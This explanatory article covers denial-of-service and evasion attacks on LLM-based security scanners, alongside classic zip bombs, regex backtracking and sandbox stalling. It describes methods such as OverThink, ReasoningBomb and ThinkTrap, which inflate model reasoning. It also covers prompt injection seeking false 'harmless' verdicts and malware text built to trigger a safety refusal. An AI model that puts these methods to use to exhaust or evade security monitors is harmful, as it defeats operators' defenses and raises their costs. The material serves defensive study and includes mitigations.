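# Denial-of-service attacks that trap AI security scanners in excessive analysis

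## How an AI security scanner works and what a scan costs

An AI security scanner uses a language model to read untrusted material, such as a software package or a proposed code change, and judge whether it is dangerous. Operators use language models because they can often work out what unfamiliar or deliberately obscured code would do, whereas fixed rules only match patterns that someone has written down. But the model has to process whatever the material contains, so an attacker who writes the material has some control over how much computation, time and money the scan takes. A denial-of-service attack makes a system too slow or too busy to serve its legitimate users. An attacker can attempt one against an AI security scanner through the content of a single file, without sending much traffic.

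AI security scanners do several jobs. One is malware triage, the first sorting of new files. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks submitted files against more than 70 antivirus engines, uses a scanner called Code Insight for this. In *Reversing at Scale*, Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) say they want it to analyse every file VirusTotal receives, more than two million a day. When they ran it on all 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal first saw on October 18, 2025, it flagged 164 as malicious, while the antivirus engines flagged 67. Some of the extra files were malware that no engine had caught, and others were grey-area tools or files flagged by mistake.

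In code review, the scanner reads changes before they enter a company's own software. The monitoring company Datadog extracts the changed lines from each pull request (a proposed change to a code base), adds details such as the author, and has a model judge the change's intent. If the model judges it malicious, the system can page a security engineer. An inexpensive model screens every change, and only those it finds suspicious get a deeper, more expensive analysis.

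Alert triage starts from the output of another detector. The pipeline in Nextron Systems' *From 114,000 OSS Artifacts to 100 Analyst Reviews a Day* (2026) runs conventional detection rules over about 114,000 newly published packages and extensions daily and flags roughly 4,618. A model then reads the matching strings with 2,048 bytes of surrounding context and passes about 100 cases to a human.

Some checks also run while an AI agent is working. VirusTotal (2026) offers VT-sentinel for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs commands on its user's computer. VT-sentinel watches the folders the agent uses, scans files as they appear, and can block suspicious programs from running.

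### One package, from upload to verdict

OpenClaw users extend the agent with "skills", small packages of instructions and scripts from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal after hundreds of malicious ones turned up (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*).

OpenClaw describes the route. ClawHub bundles a new skill into a ZIP file and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents. If VirusTotal already holds a Code Insight verdict for that fingerprint, ClawHub gets it back immediately and no model runs. Otherwise it uploads the bundle for a fresh analysis. (Changing one byte produces a new fingerprint, so the lookup saves nothing against somebody who wants the model to run.)

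The scanner then extracts the text, which is simple for a skill. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, starts from the skill's main instruction file and goes through any scripts it references. The scanner must shrink larger material first. For compiled Apple programs, Quintero and colleagues extract entry points, strings and summaries of selected functions, so one model call is enough for a program of any size.

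Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, built a comparable step for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Their tool compares a new version with the previous one, strips comments, standardises variable names and removes repeated code. This cut the average input from about 546,000 tokens for a whole package to about 25,000. (A token is the unit of text, often a few characters, that models read and write and that providers bill for.) Shrinking the input usually took a couple of seconds, but for 2 of 2,000 ordinary updates it took more than an hour, which held up the scan before any model was involved. The cause was apparently gigantic files with whole libraries bundled inside.

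An AI scanner sends the model a single stretch of text. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) explains that this text usually starts with the operator's instructions, roughly "you are a malware analyst, judge this file", followed directly by the suspect file. The model cannot reliably detect where the instructions end and the file begins.

The model's answer is also text, which ordinary software has to parse into a verdict. Wyss and colleagues point out that a model asked for a plain yes or no may not give one, and that a model asked for numerical scores may give scores that contradict its own explanation. They instead trained a small classifier to interpret free-text answers. Even then, five of the answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash were streams of seemingly random words and characters. LAMPS, the scanner for Python packages in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026),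 splits the work further by assigning retrieval, file filtering, classification and the combining of verdicts to separate agents.

ClawHub automatically approves skills rated "benign", adds a warning to "suspicious" ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of "malicious" ones. It re-scans all active skills daily in case a clean one becomes malicious.

### Tokens, reasoning and time

Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a 10 kB web page comes to about 2,500 tokens, or four bytes per token. This ratio is approximate because code can split into tokens differently from prose, and Anthropic warns that its newer models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text.

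The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, counting both its input and its output. The specifications in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

Many current models write reasoning tokens while working towards an answer. OpenAI does not show these to the customer, but it bills them as output, and they take up space in the context window. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says a response usually uses from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the difficulty of the problem. Operators can choose a level of reasoning effort, but within that level the model still writes more for complex tasks than for simple ones, and the attacker can write a large part of a scanner's task.

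An operator can also set an output cap, which limits the total number of tokens the model generates for reasoning and the answer in one call. If the model hits the cap while still reasoning, the call can end with no visible answer, but the operator still pays for the input and the reasoning. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. However, a cap high enough for a scanner to analyze a difficult benign file also lets a malicious one use up that many tokens.

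Output is slow because each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model has to produce them one after another. The whole input exists when the call begins, so the hardware can process many of its tokens in parallel. As a result, query time did not depend on input size in Wyss and colleagues' measurements. GPT-4o, an older model without a separate reasoning stage, averaged 9.91 seconds per query and never took more than 41 seconds.

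A reasoning model can take far longer. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured that model, Anthropic's most capable on general sale, at 98 output tokens a second. At that speed, 3,300 tokens take 34 seconds, and the model's maximum output of 128,000 tokens would take about 22 minutes.

### The cost of one call

The bill for a call has two main parts:

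cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

OpenAI adds a term to this formula for cached input, which is text that the provider has processed recently and charges less to process again. Caching reduces the cost of the scanner's own instructions, which are the same on every call, but saves little on a file that nobody has uploaded before.

Take a 10 kB installation script, about 2,500 tokens, and suppose the scanner's instructions add 500. Suppose also that the model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. (A billing example in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* has the same output, and the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens.) With the November 2026 list prices from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and ignoring differences in how the models split text, the scan costs:

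| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0003 | $0.0017 | $0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.006 | $0.033 | $0.039 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.024 | $0.132 | $0.156 |

All of these models charge five times as much for output as for input, so output makes up about 85% of the bill in every row. Output can also grow without the file getting any longer. If the same script drove Fable 5.2 to its maximum output, the call would cost $5.14, or 33 times as much. This is the most one call could cost, not a forecast, and a scan that calls tools over many turns can cost more.

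Raising the input cost requires a bigger file. Filling Fable 5.2's million-token window would take about 4 MB of text and cost about $8. Haiku 5.5's pricing makes moderate padding more effective, because the higher rate applies to the entire prompt once it passes 100,000 tokens. Increasing a prompt from 99,000 to 101,000 tokens raises the cost of reading it from about one cent to about five.

Real scanners can be much cheaper than the worked example. Nextron Systems reports that its triage model uses a daily average of 20.9 million input tokens and 122,700 output tokens, at a cost of $2.88. Across 4,618 packages, that averages about 4,500 input tokens, 27 output tokens and 0.06 cents per package. An average of 27 output tokens leaves no room for lengthy reasoning, so an attacker has little to prolong as long as the operator keeps answers that short. The model's analysis is also shallower,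 and Nextron leaves closer inspection to a separate tool that only a human analyst can start.

### Exhaustion and other aims

An attacker who drives up these costs can cause denial of wallet, in which the victim's usage bill rises while the service may stay available. Whether the main harm is a higher bill or slower service depends largely on how the operator has set up its capacity. If only a fixed number of scans can run at once, files that take a long time to scan hold up the queue and legitimate users wait. An operator can keep the queue short by renting as much capacity as it needs, but its bill then rises. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover both kinds of harm in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, and note that they affect model providers as well as the customers who use the models.

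Scanners that don't use language models can also time out. Wyss and colleagues compared their scanner with RogueOne, a conventional program that traces how data moves through code, and gave RogueOne an hour per package. RogueOne ended in a timeout or another error on 160 of 2,000 ordinary updates. Complex obfuscation and branching loops made a timeout more likely, and malware authors already have other reasons to write such code.

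An ordinary web service can often protect itself by rejecting strange requests before doing any heavy computation. A security scanner is much less able to do this, because its job is to judge strange files. Nextron's rules keep 96% of packages from reaching the model, but an attacker can easily make a package look dangerous enough to be in the other 4%. Wyss and colleagues tested an update that decoded and ran an obscured string, and every model called it malicious even though the string only printed a greeting. If scanners skipped files that are hard to analyze, malware authors would make their files hard to analyze. Rejecting all such files unread would block many legitimate packages, since about one in six of the whole packages in the same study was too large for a context window of 128,000 tokens.

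Most attackers so far have wanted a false "harmless" verdict from AI security scanners, rather than exhaustion. The familiar method is prompt injection, text inside the file that tells the model to report the file as harmless. When this works, the scan costs roughly the usual amount but gives the wrong answer. Prompt injection may not be the best method, though. The models that Wyss and colleagues tested flagged every injection attempt as malicious, but spreading the harmful code across a large update and assembling telltale strings piece by piece did get past them.

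An attacker may also try to make the model refuse the scan. Cohen found a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that opened with text designed to trigger the model provider's safety filter, so that the scan would stop without a verdict. Exhausting the scanner's resources can also prevent a verdict, but a refusal can do so while using few of them.

A flood of ordinary requests consumes resources through the number of requests rather than the amount each one uses. It doesn't require an attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the cost of reasoning were enough to disrupt the service. Limiting uploads per account helps against a flood, but it won't stop one file from costing 33 times as much to scan as another.

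Wyss and colleagues raise another variant, in which an attacker submits many harmless packages built to look malicious. Each scan could be quick and cheap, but the alerts would overload the people who review them. At Nextron, reviewers currently get about 100 cases a day.

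## How a small input can cause a large amount of work

A 10 kB script that drives Claude Fable 5.2 to its maximum output costs 33 times as much to scan as an ordinary script of the same size. This factor is the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = cost of processing a crafted input / cost of processing a benign input of the same length

The amplification ratio compares the resources (time, computation or money) needed to scan an input with those needed to scan an ordinary input of the same length. The lengths have to match because longer inputs take more resources anyway. A 4 MB text file takes roughly 50 times the resources of an ordinary 10 kB script, but any other 4 MB text would take about the same, so its amplification ratio is about 1. An operator can deal with such a file by limiting file size, but that limit would not stop a 10 kB script written to cause excessive analysis.

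Some types of input take longer to check than others of the same length, so matching the length isn't always enough for a fair comparison. Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, attacked Snort, a widely used program that checks network traffic against rules describing known attacks. Per gigabyte, Snort took 1.5 million times as long to process their worst attack as it took to process average traffic. However, the attack packets were email traffic, which Snort checks more slowly than most other traffic. The attack took 233,000 times as long as ordinary email, which is the better measure of what the crafting added. Similarly, it makes sense to compare a crafted installation script with ordinary installation scripts.

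The amplification ratio doesn't account for the resources the attacker uses. Dividing the resources the defender uses by those the attacker uses gives a second ratio, which can be very different. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) used about an hour of computation to find text strings that slow down the programming language Perl. Loading the strings then took Perl almost two hours, which was over 3,000 times as long as normal but only about twice as long as finding them. That factor of two understates the attacker's advantage, since the same strings work against every server running that version of Perl. Conversely, 4 MB of filler text has an amplification ratio of about 1, but it costs the attacker almost nothing to generate and the operator $8 to scan.

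### Decompression bombs

A scanner has to unpack a compressed archive to inspect its contents. A decompression bomb is a small archive that unpacks to an enormous amount of data.

DEFLATE, the usual compression algorithm in zip files, cannot shrink data by more than a factor of 1,032. Older zip bombs got around this limit by nesting zip files inside zip files. The best known, 42.zip, is 42 kB and expands to 4.5 petabytes if a program unpacks all six layers. Most programs unpack only the outer layer, which yields a harmless 0.6 MB.

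In *A better zip bomb*, Fifield (2019) removed the need for nesting. A zip file ends with a directory that lists each file and where it starts, and Fifield pointed many entries to a single block of highly compressed data. In a simple example, a 1,000-byte block unpacks to 1 MB, and each additional directory entry adds 47 bytes to the zip file and another 1 MB to the output.

Some unzip programs reject this simple version because the file names don't match, so the full version gives each file its own header. That raises the overhead to about 81 bytes per file, ignoring names. An archive of X bytes containing N files then unpacks to about

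output = 1,032 × N × (X − 81N) bytes

The bracketed term is the space left for the shared block, which each of the N files includes in full. The output is largest when the headers and the block each take up about half the archive. It then grows with the square of the archive size X, so doubling X quadruples the output. Fifield's 42 kB archive unpacks to 5.5 GB, and a 10 MB one unpacks to 281 TB.

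Those sizes give compression ratios of 129,000 and 28 million. The amplification ratios are lower because they compare each bomb with an ordinary archive of the same size, which also expands. If an ordinary 42 kB archive unpacks to three times its size, the smaller bomb has an amplification ratio of about 43,000 in bytes written.

Böck (2019), in *clamav*, reported that Fifield's files caused extreme processor use and very long scans in ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner. When ClamAV ran as a background service, interrupting the scan didn't stop the load. Mail servers often use ClamAV to check incoming messages, so an attacker could make a server unusable by emailing it one of these files. Turning off archive scanning would prevent this, but ClamAV would then not check compressed files.

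ClamAV's developers released a fix, but Fifield got past it with slight variations on the same method. The next version added a time limit for each scan, two minutes by default (ClamAV, 2019). Fifield explains that recognizing bombs is not enough because some don't use overlapping files, the sizes declared in an archive can be false, and two programs may find different files in the same zip archive. Fifield therefore recommends limiting the time, memory and disk space available to the unpacking program, whatever the archive looks like.

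### Inputs that trigger an algorithm's worst case

An algorithmic complexity attack needs only a small amount of data, which it makes a program process in the slowest possible way.

Crosby and Wallach attacked hash tables, which programs use to look items up quickly. A hash table computes a bucket number from each item's content, so the program can find an item without searching through all the others. If an attacker picks items that all land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. Inserting n items then takes about n²/2 comparisons instead of roughly n. Crosby and Wallach measured the effect on three programs:

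| Program | Input | Ordinary input | Attack input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squid, a web cache | about 143,000 web addresses | 10.55 minutes | 14.57 minutes | 1.4 |
| Bro, a network intrusion detector | about 64,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.5 minutes | 52 |
| Perl 5.6.1 | about 90,000 strings | under 2 seconds | 6,506 seconds | over 3,000 |

In the Perl test, Crosby and Wallach used two versions of Perl with different hash functions. They prepared a set of strings to slow each one, then loaded both sets into both versions. Each set loaded slowly only in the version it targeted, so neither the length nor the number of strings could explain the difference.

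Bro is closer to an AI security scanner because it inspects traffic that attackers may have written. Under attack, it could process 24 packets a second instead of 1,200. An attacker sending 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, made Bro drop 71% of its incoming traffic. Crosby and Wallach point out that an attacker could use this to hide another attack from Bro.

Smith and colleagues tested this kind of attack on Snort. A Snort rule can require several strings to appear in order, say A, then B, then C, then D. Suppose a packet contains A 100 times, then B 100 times, then C 100 times, and no D. Snort tries all one million combinations of an A, a B and a C before determining that the rule doesn't match. About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. Processing time also grew much faster than input length, rising almost sixteenfold when Snort joined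 two attack packets together before checking them.

In a live test, Smith and colleagues sent 300 copies of an exploit used by the Nimda worm past Snort over five minutes. Snort normally detected all 300. When they also sent one packet every three seconds designed to trigger backtracking, which took only about 4 kilobits a second, Snort detected none. The only signs of trouble were high processor use and an occasional port-scan warning.

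Regular expressions, a common pattern language for detection rules, can be even worse. For example, the pattern `^(a+)+$` matches any text made up of one or more groups of the letter a. Given 30 a's, a matcher that works by backtracking puts them all in one group and succeeds immediately. If the last a is replaced with an exclamation mark, the text can't match, but the matcher rejects it only after trying every way of dividing the remaining 29 a's into groups.

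Three letters can be divided into groups in four ways: aaa, aa-a, a-aa and a-a-a. Each additional letter doubles the number of ways, because it can either join the last group or start a new one. A text of n letters can therefore be divided in 2^(n−1) ways, which is about 268 million for 29 letters. A matcher that tries ten million ways a second needs about 27 seconds to try them all and reject the text, and ten more letters would raise that to more than seven hours.

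### Faster algorithms with the same answers

Each of these attacks can be fixed without changing the program's answers. For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing, in which the program uses a secret key to pick its hash function at random, so the attacker can't predict which items will share a bucket. This is slower, but in one benchmark a universal hash function still processed 33 MB a second, compared with 50 MB for a very simple insecure one.

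Smith and colleagues changed Snort to remember which checks it had already tried at which position in the packet. If the rule still hasn't matched, those checks must have led to failure, so Snort can skip them. This technique, called memoization, cut the worst slowdown relative to average traffic from a factor of 1.5 million to about 6. It increased memory use by less than 0.1%, and Snort again detected all 300 exploits. Gentoo's security advisory *Snort* (2007) lists 2.6.1.2 as the first version without the flaw.

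A regular expression matcher can avoid backtracking by using a finite automaton, which reads each character once and tracks only which positions in the pattern are still possible. In the example above, the state after any number of a's is "only a's so far", and the exclamation mark then rules out a match. Rejecting the 30-character text takes 30 steps, and each additional character adds one step instead of doubling the work.

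However, automata can need a lot of memory. Smith and colleagues note that combining the automata for many rules can make the result exponentially large. Rules that can express more are also harder to match in a predictable amount of time. According to *Robust and Fast Pattern Matching for Intrusion Detection* (2010), precise descriptions of attacks need an expressive rule language, but a single rule in such a language can slow a backtracking detector to nearly one packet per second.

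Some programs use limits instead. The web server Apache accepts at most 100 header fields per request by default, so even a quadratic algorithm finishes quickly. Crosby and Wallach also found a DNS cache, which stores the addresses of internet domains, that stops searching after checking 100 entries in a bucket and treats the address as missing. This does little harm because the cache can fetch the address again, whereas a security scanner that stops early has no verdict.

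### Programs that stall or overload a sandbox

A sandbox runs a suspicious program on an isolated system and records what it does. The sandbox generally can't determine in advance how long a program will run, so it ends the analysis after a fixed time, often a few minutes. Malware authors can exploit this limit by making the program waste time before it does anything malicious.

A sandbox can skip calls to the standard "sleep" functions, so simply waiting doesn't work well. *The Power of Procrastination* (Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel, 2011) describes a better method, taken from real malware. The program called a Windows function that returns how long the computer has been running, in a loop that repeated 15 million times. This took milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The researchers' sandbox, Anubis, recorded details before and after every call, which meant 60 million logging operations.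 They estimated that the loop would take about ten hours there.

This slowdown compares the same program in two environments, so it isn't an amplification ratio. The sandbox stops after four minutes regardless, and any program that runs that long requires about the same amount of work from it. The attacker benefits because the sandbox's report shows nothing malicious.

Kolbitsch and colleagues built a tool called Hasten to get past such loops. Every five seconds, it checks whether the program is making normal progress, based on the number, success and variety of its requests to the operating system. If progress looks abnormal, Hasten looks for the loop responsible and turns off most of the logging inside it. If that isn't enough, it forces the program out of the loop. Later code may need a value that the loop would have computed, so Hasten calculates that value separately at full speed.

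Kolbitsch and colleagues tested Hasten on 29,102 malware samples that were still running after four minutes. Hasten detected low progress in 9,826 of them, although many of these were waiting for something. It identified a loop in 6,237, and 1,552 of those then showed behavior that the ordinary sandbox had missed. A malware author who knew about Hasten could try to evade it by making varied, successful requests at a normal rate. The researchers suggest adding more detectors in response, such as one that counts how much new code the program runs.

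*Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (Gkritsis, Patsakis and Stergiopoulos, 2025) describes an attack on the part of the system that stores and displays the analysis record. A test program starts a copy of itself, which starts another copy, and so on, until the last copy carries out a malicious action. Many sandboxes store each process inside the entry for the process that started it, so a long chain produces a deeply nested record. Common data formats and databases often allow only about 64 to 128 levels of nesting.

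Seven of the 18 products tested failed in some way. Some lost all or part of the behavioral report, and others' dashboards froze. These are failures rather than measured slowdowns, so they don't give an amplification ratio.

A thesis of the same title by Gkritsis (2026) gives results for individual products. Triage, a commercial sandbox, scored the test program 1 out of 10, effectively benign, even though the program had opened a remote-control connection to the attacker. In CAPEv2, an open-source sandbox, the database rejected records with more than 100 nested levels or 16 MB of data. CAPEv2 produced usable reports in runs of up to 120 seconds, but several runs of 180 seconds or more ended with no recorded behavior or no report, because the program had generated too much data to store.

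Several endpoint products, which protect computers in everyday use, were not vulnerable because they detected that a program was starting too many processes and killed it before the record grew large. Gkritsis and colleagues attribute this to the products' purpose rather than to better data handling. An endpoint product can stop a program at the first sign of suspicious behavior, but a sandbox is supposed to let it continue.

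### Which repairs work for a language model

The algorithmic repairs don't carry over well to language models. Memoization is safe in Snort because the rules define the correct answer independently of how Snort finds it, so one can prove that skipping a check doesn't change the result. A language model has no such definition of the correct verdict. Its verdict depends on the reasoning it writes, so shortening the reasoning may also change the verdict. A language model is an extreme case of the trade-off between expressiveness and predictability. It can look for almost anything an operator can describe, but the length of its output is hard to predict because it depends on what the file means.

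An operator could vary the scanner's instructions or switch between models at random, much as universal hashing switches between hash functions. This might help a little, since it could defeat an input tuned to the quirks of one model. It would probably help less than it does in hashing, because colliding strings are slow only for one particular hash function, while a program that takes a lot of work to understand probably does so for most models.

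Limits do carry over, and they bound the amplification ratio of a single call. For the 10 kB script on Fable 5.2, an output cap of 25,000 tokens lowers the maximum cost to $1.02 and the maximum ratio from 33 to 6.6.

An unpacking limit is easier to set than a cap on a model's output. Fifield's small bomb unpacks to tens of thousands of times more data than an ordinary archive of its size, so even a very generous limit can stop it early. Ordinary reasoning varies so much in length that there is no comparable gap between normal output and output under attack. Ratios of 6.6 or 33 are much smaller than Snort's 1.5 million, partly because an ordinary AI scan already takes so much computation.

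The closest parallel is sandbox stalling, in which malware delays its harmful behavior until the sandbox's time limit expires. In both cases, operators can't know in advance how long the analysis needs, so they have little basis for stopping it before it reaches the time limit or output cap. A tool like Hasten, which detects stalling in sandboxes, could monitor a model's reasoning for signs that it is stuck, and should catch obvious repetition fairly easily. Slow but varied reasoning is harder to assess. Hasten can count requests to the operating system and check whether each one succeeded, but 10,000 tokens spent decoding a string may be essential or pointless, and it's hard to tell which without decoding the string.

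Attackers can also stall a language model without slowing down their malware. A stalling loop has to finish quickly on the victim's computer, because a long delay gives the user or an antivirus program more time to notice. Text that prolongs a model's reasoning can sit in a part of the file that never runs.

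## Inputs that prolong a model's reasoning

To make a model write for longer, an attacker has to delay its stopping point. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special stopping token that ends the output. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks the stopping token or the output reaches its cap. Reasoning models also produce, in the same way, a marker that ends the reasoning and starts the answer.

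If a model had the same probability p of stopping at every step, its output would average 1/p tokens, so lowering p from 0.1% to 0.01% would lengthen it from 1,000 tokens to 10,000. In real models, p is close to zero in the middle of a sentence or calculation and rises once the text looks finished. An input can therefore prolong the output by adding a long side problem to work through, or by presenting contradictions that are hard to resolve, so that the text never quite looks finished. An input can also make the stopping token unlikely whatever the text says.

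### Making the stopping token unlikely

The earliest attacks didn't depend on what the input meant. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that an automated search selects because they use a lot of energy and time. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sponge examples increased the energy use and delay of real translation services by up to 6,000 times. Part of the method exploited a component of translation models that most current language models lack, and *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes that part as ineffective against the newer design.

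In Engorgio (Dong and colleagues, 2025), the attacker uses the internal calculations of a copy of the model to adjust a prompt until the stopping token becomes very unlikely, so the output can approach the maximum length. The resulting prompts are gibberish, and they seem to work poorly on models whose internals the attacker can't see. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Engorgio prompts on ten models and reported average responses of between 282 and 731 tokens, depending on the length of the prompt, compared with 1,158 for ordinary factual questions.

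ThinkTrap lengthens a model's output without access to its internals. The attacker submits 20-token prompts through the ordinary interface, and a search program adjusts them based on the length of the responses. Li and colleagues tested it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, a small model without a reasoning stage, with responses capped at 4,096 tokens. ThinkTrap could reach that cap after a search that used 10,000 tokens on four of the models and up to 100,000 on the others. In their examples, the search cost between 2 and 44 cents. They compared ThinkTrap with other attacks rather than with ordinary prompts, so the results don't give an amplification ratio. They also didn't measure whether answers were correct, and it's unclear what a correct answer to such a prompt would be.

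Li and colleagues overloaded a small server by sending it ten attack prompts a minute. The server ran a model with 8 billion parameters on four older consumer graphics cards, with the output cap raised to 32,768 tokens. Each prompt caused about four minutes of computation. Unfinished responses accumulated until the server ran out of memory after the 80th prompt, and many requests failed or timed out. The 80-prompt threshold doesn't carry over to a commercial service, which has far more capacity, but the same thing happens on any server that receives requests for long responses faster than it can complete them.

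ThinkTrap prompts don't carry over well between models. Prompts tuned to the 8-billion-parameter model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models and from unrelated ones. They worked better on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 outputs. An attacker would therefore need to know roughly which model a scanner uses. The prompt would also have to work inside a file and after the scanner's instructions, whereas Li and colleagues sent each prompt on its own.

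### Posing a costly side problem

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) attacked a model indirectly by planting an unrelated problem in a document that an application would read while answering a user's question. The model worked through the problem in its reasoning and then answered the question. The attacker needs to be able to edit the document and to query either the target model or a similar one in advance.

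Models can reason longer about a Sudoku than about problems that people find much harder. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 and questions about quantum physics took 1,464. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because they can end up redoing earlier work after each check. Most of their experiments used Markov decision processes, which are planning problems that involve repeatedly recalculating the value of different choices.

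Nine models answered the same questions with and without the planted problem. The table shows results for five of them on FreshQA, whose questions come with long Wikipedia articles, and SQuAD, whose questions come with short passages.

| Model | FreshQA reasoning tokens | FreshQA accuracy | SQuAD reasoning tokens | SQuAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 100% → 100% |
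| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 100% → 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 97% → 98% |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 60% → 60% | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 99% → 98% |

The 46-fold increase is so large mainly because the SQuAD questions are easy and need little reasoning on their own. The planted problem added about 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning in both sets. It also made the input about 330 tokens longer, so the inputs compared weren't equal in length, but 330 tokens of ordinary text would hardly cause thousands of tokens of reasoning.

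Answers usually stayed correct. On a third set of questions, which test reasoning about long stories, Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%. The attack had little effect on DeepSeek-R1 on that set, at most about doubling its token use. Fitting the planted problem to its document and improving it with an automated search made the attack stronger. GPT-5 then used 15,500 reasoning tokens per FreshQA question, about 28 times as many as normal, with no loss of accuracy.

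Lowering o1's reasoning effort reduced the number of reasoning tokens it used under attack, but not the ratio to its normal use. It used 10,180 tokens at high effort, 13 times the normal amount for that setting, and 4,940 at low effort, 14 times the normal amount.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked coding agents by planting problems in skills, README files (a project's introductory documentation) and code. The problems planted in skills raised reasoning from 186 to 795 tokens for Codex, from 225 to 622 for Claude Code, and from 722 to 9,175 for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. All the resulting software passed its tests. Claude Code's other output grew too, bringing its total output from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, because agents often wrote extra files to solve the planted problem.

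ReasoningBomb uses the side problem as the entire request. The attacker is an ordinary user of a chat service, typically on a flat subscription fee, who sends it a short puzzle. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write these puzzles. Rewarding it for the length of real responses would have become slower as the puzzles improved, since seven increasingly effective puzzles took between 23 and 191 seconds each to test. So they built a small program that predicts the length of the response from an open model's internal state just after it has processed a puzzle. Each prediction takes a fraction of a millisecond. The predictions were only moderately accurate on new puzzles (a correlation of 0.56), but that was enough to tell better puzzles from worse ones. The attacker therefore needs access to the internals of one open model for training, but only ordinary access to the model under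 attack.

The puzzles produced an average of 18,759 output tokens across ten models. How impressive that is depends on the baseline:

| Model | Factual question | Competition maths problem | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Kimi K2 | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
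| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The average response to a puzzle is 16 times as long as the response to a factual question, but only 1.6 times as long as the response to a problem from AIME, a US mathematics competition. On Kimi K2, the competition problems drew longer responses than the puzzles did. Liu and colleagues also report an amplification ratio (output tokens divided by input tokens) of 287 for their shortest puzzles, but any short prompt that needs long reasoning has a high ratio, and an unaltered competition problem scores 97. Their results cover the length of responses but not their correctness, and correctness matters less here because the puzzle is the user's only question.

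Long responses can take over a server even when they are rare. If a fraction f of requests are malicious and each takes A times as long as an ordinary one, their share of the computing time is

share = fA / (1 − f + fA)

With f = 0.1 and A = 16, this comes to 64%. Liu and colleagues measured nearly the same share when they made 10% of the requests to a server malicious and allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens. The server also completed only half as many legitimate requests per minute. With 1% of requests malicious, the attack took up 21% of the computing time.

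### Contradictions that resist resolution

A model can eventually finish a side problem because it usually has a solution, but models often keep looking for a solution to an inconsistent problem, which may not have one.

Wang and colleagues published an attack in May 2026 that uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding and selection, to produce inconsistent problems. Their program splits mathematics problems into premises and a question, then deletes premises or moves them between problems. It keeps the versions that draw the longest and most hesitant responses, and repeats this for five rounds. The attacker only needs to send about 60 queries per model and read the responses.

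The tests covered DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the original problems as the baseline. The increase in response length varied widely. DeepSeek-R1's average response to a set of competition-level problems grew 25-fold, from 355 tokens to 8,817, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on a set of simple word problems grew 1.3-fold, from 455 to 594. The paper's main figure, a 26-fold increase, compares the longest response to an altered problem with the longest response to an original one. Even the averages somewhat overstate the effect, because they come from the last round, after the program had already selected for length. Wang and colleagues measured only the length of responses, and many of the altered problems wouldn't have a correct answer.

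They also tested problems from which other researchers had removed a premise by hand. These raised DeepSeek-R1's average from 355 to 4,323 tokens, about half the increase from the automated attack. A missing premise alone can apparently make a model waste many tokens.

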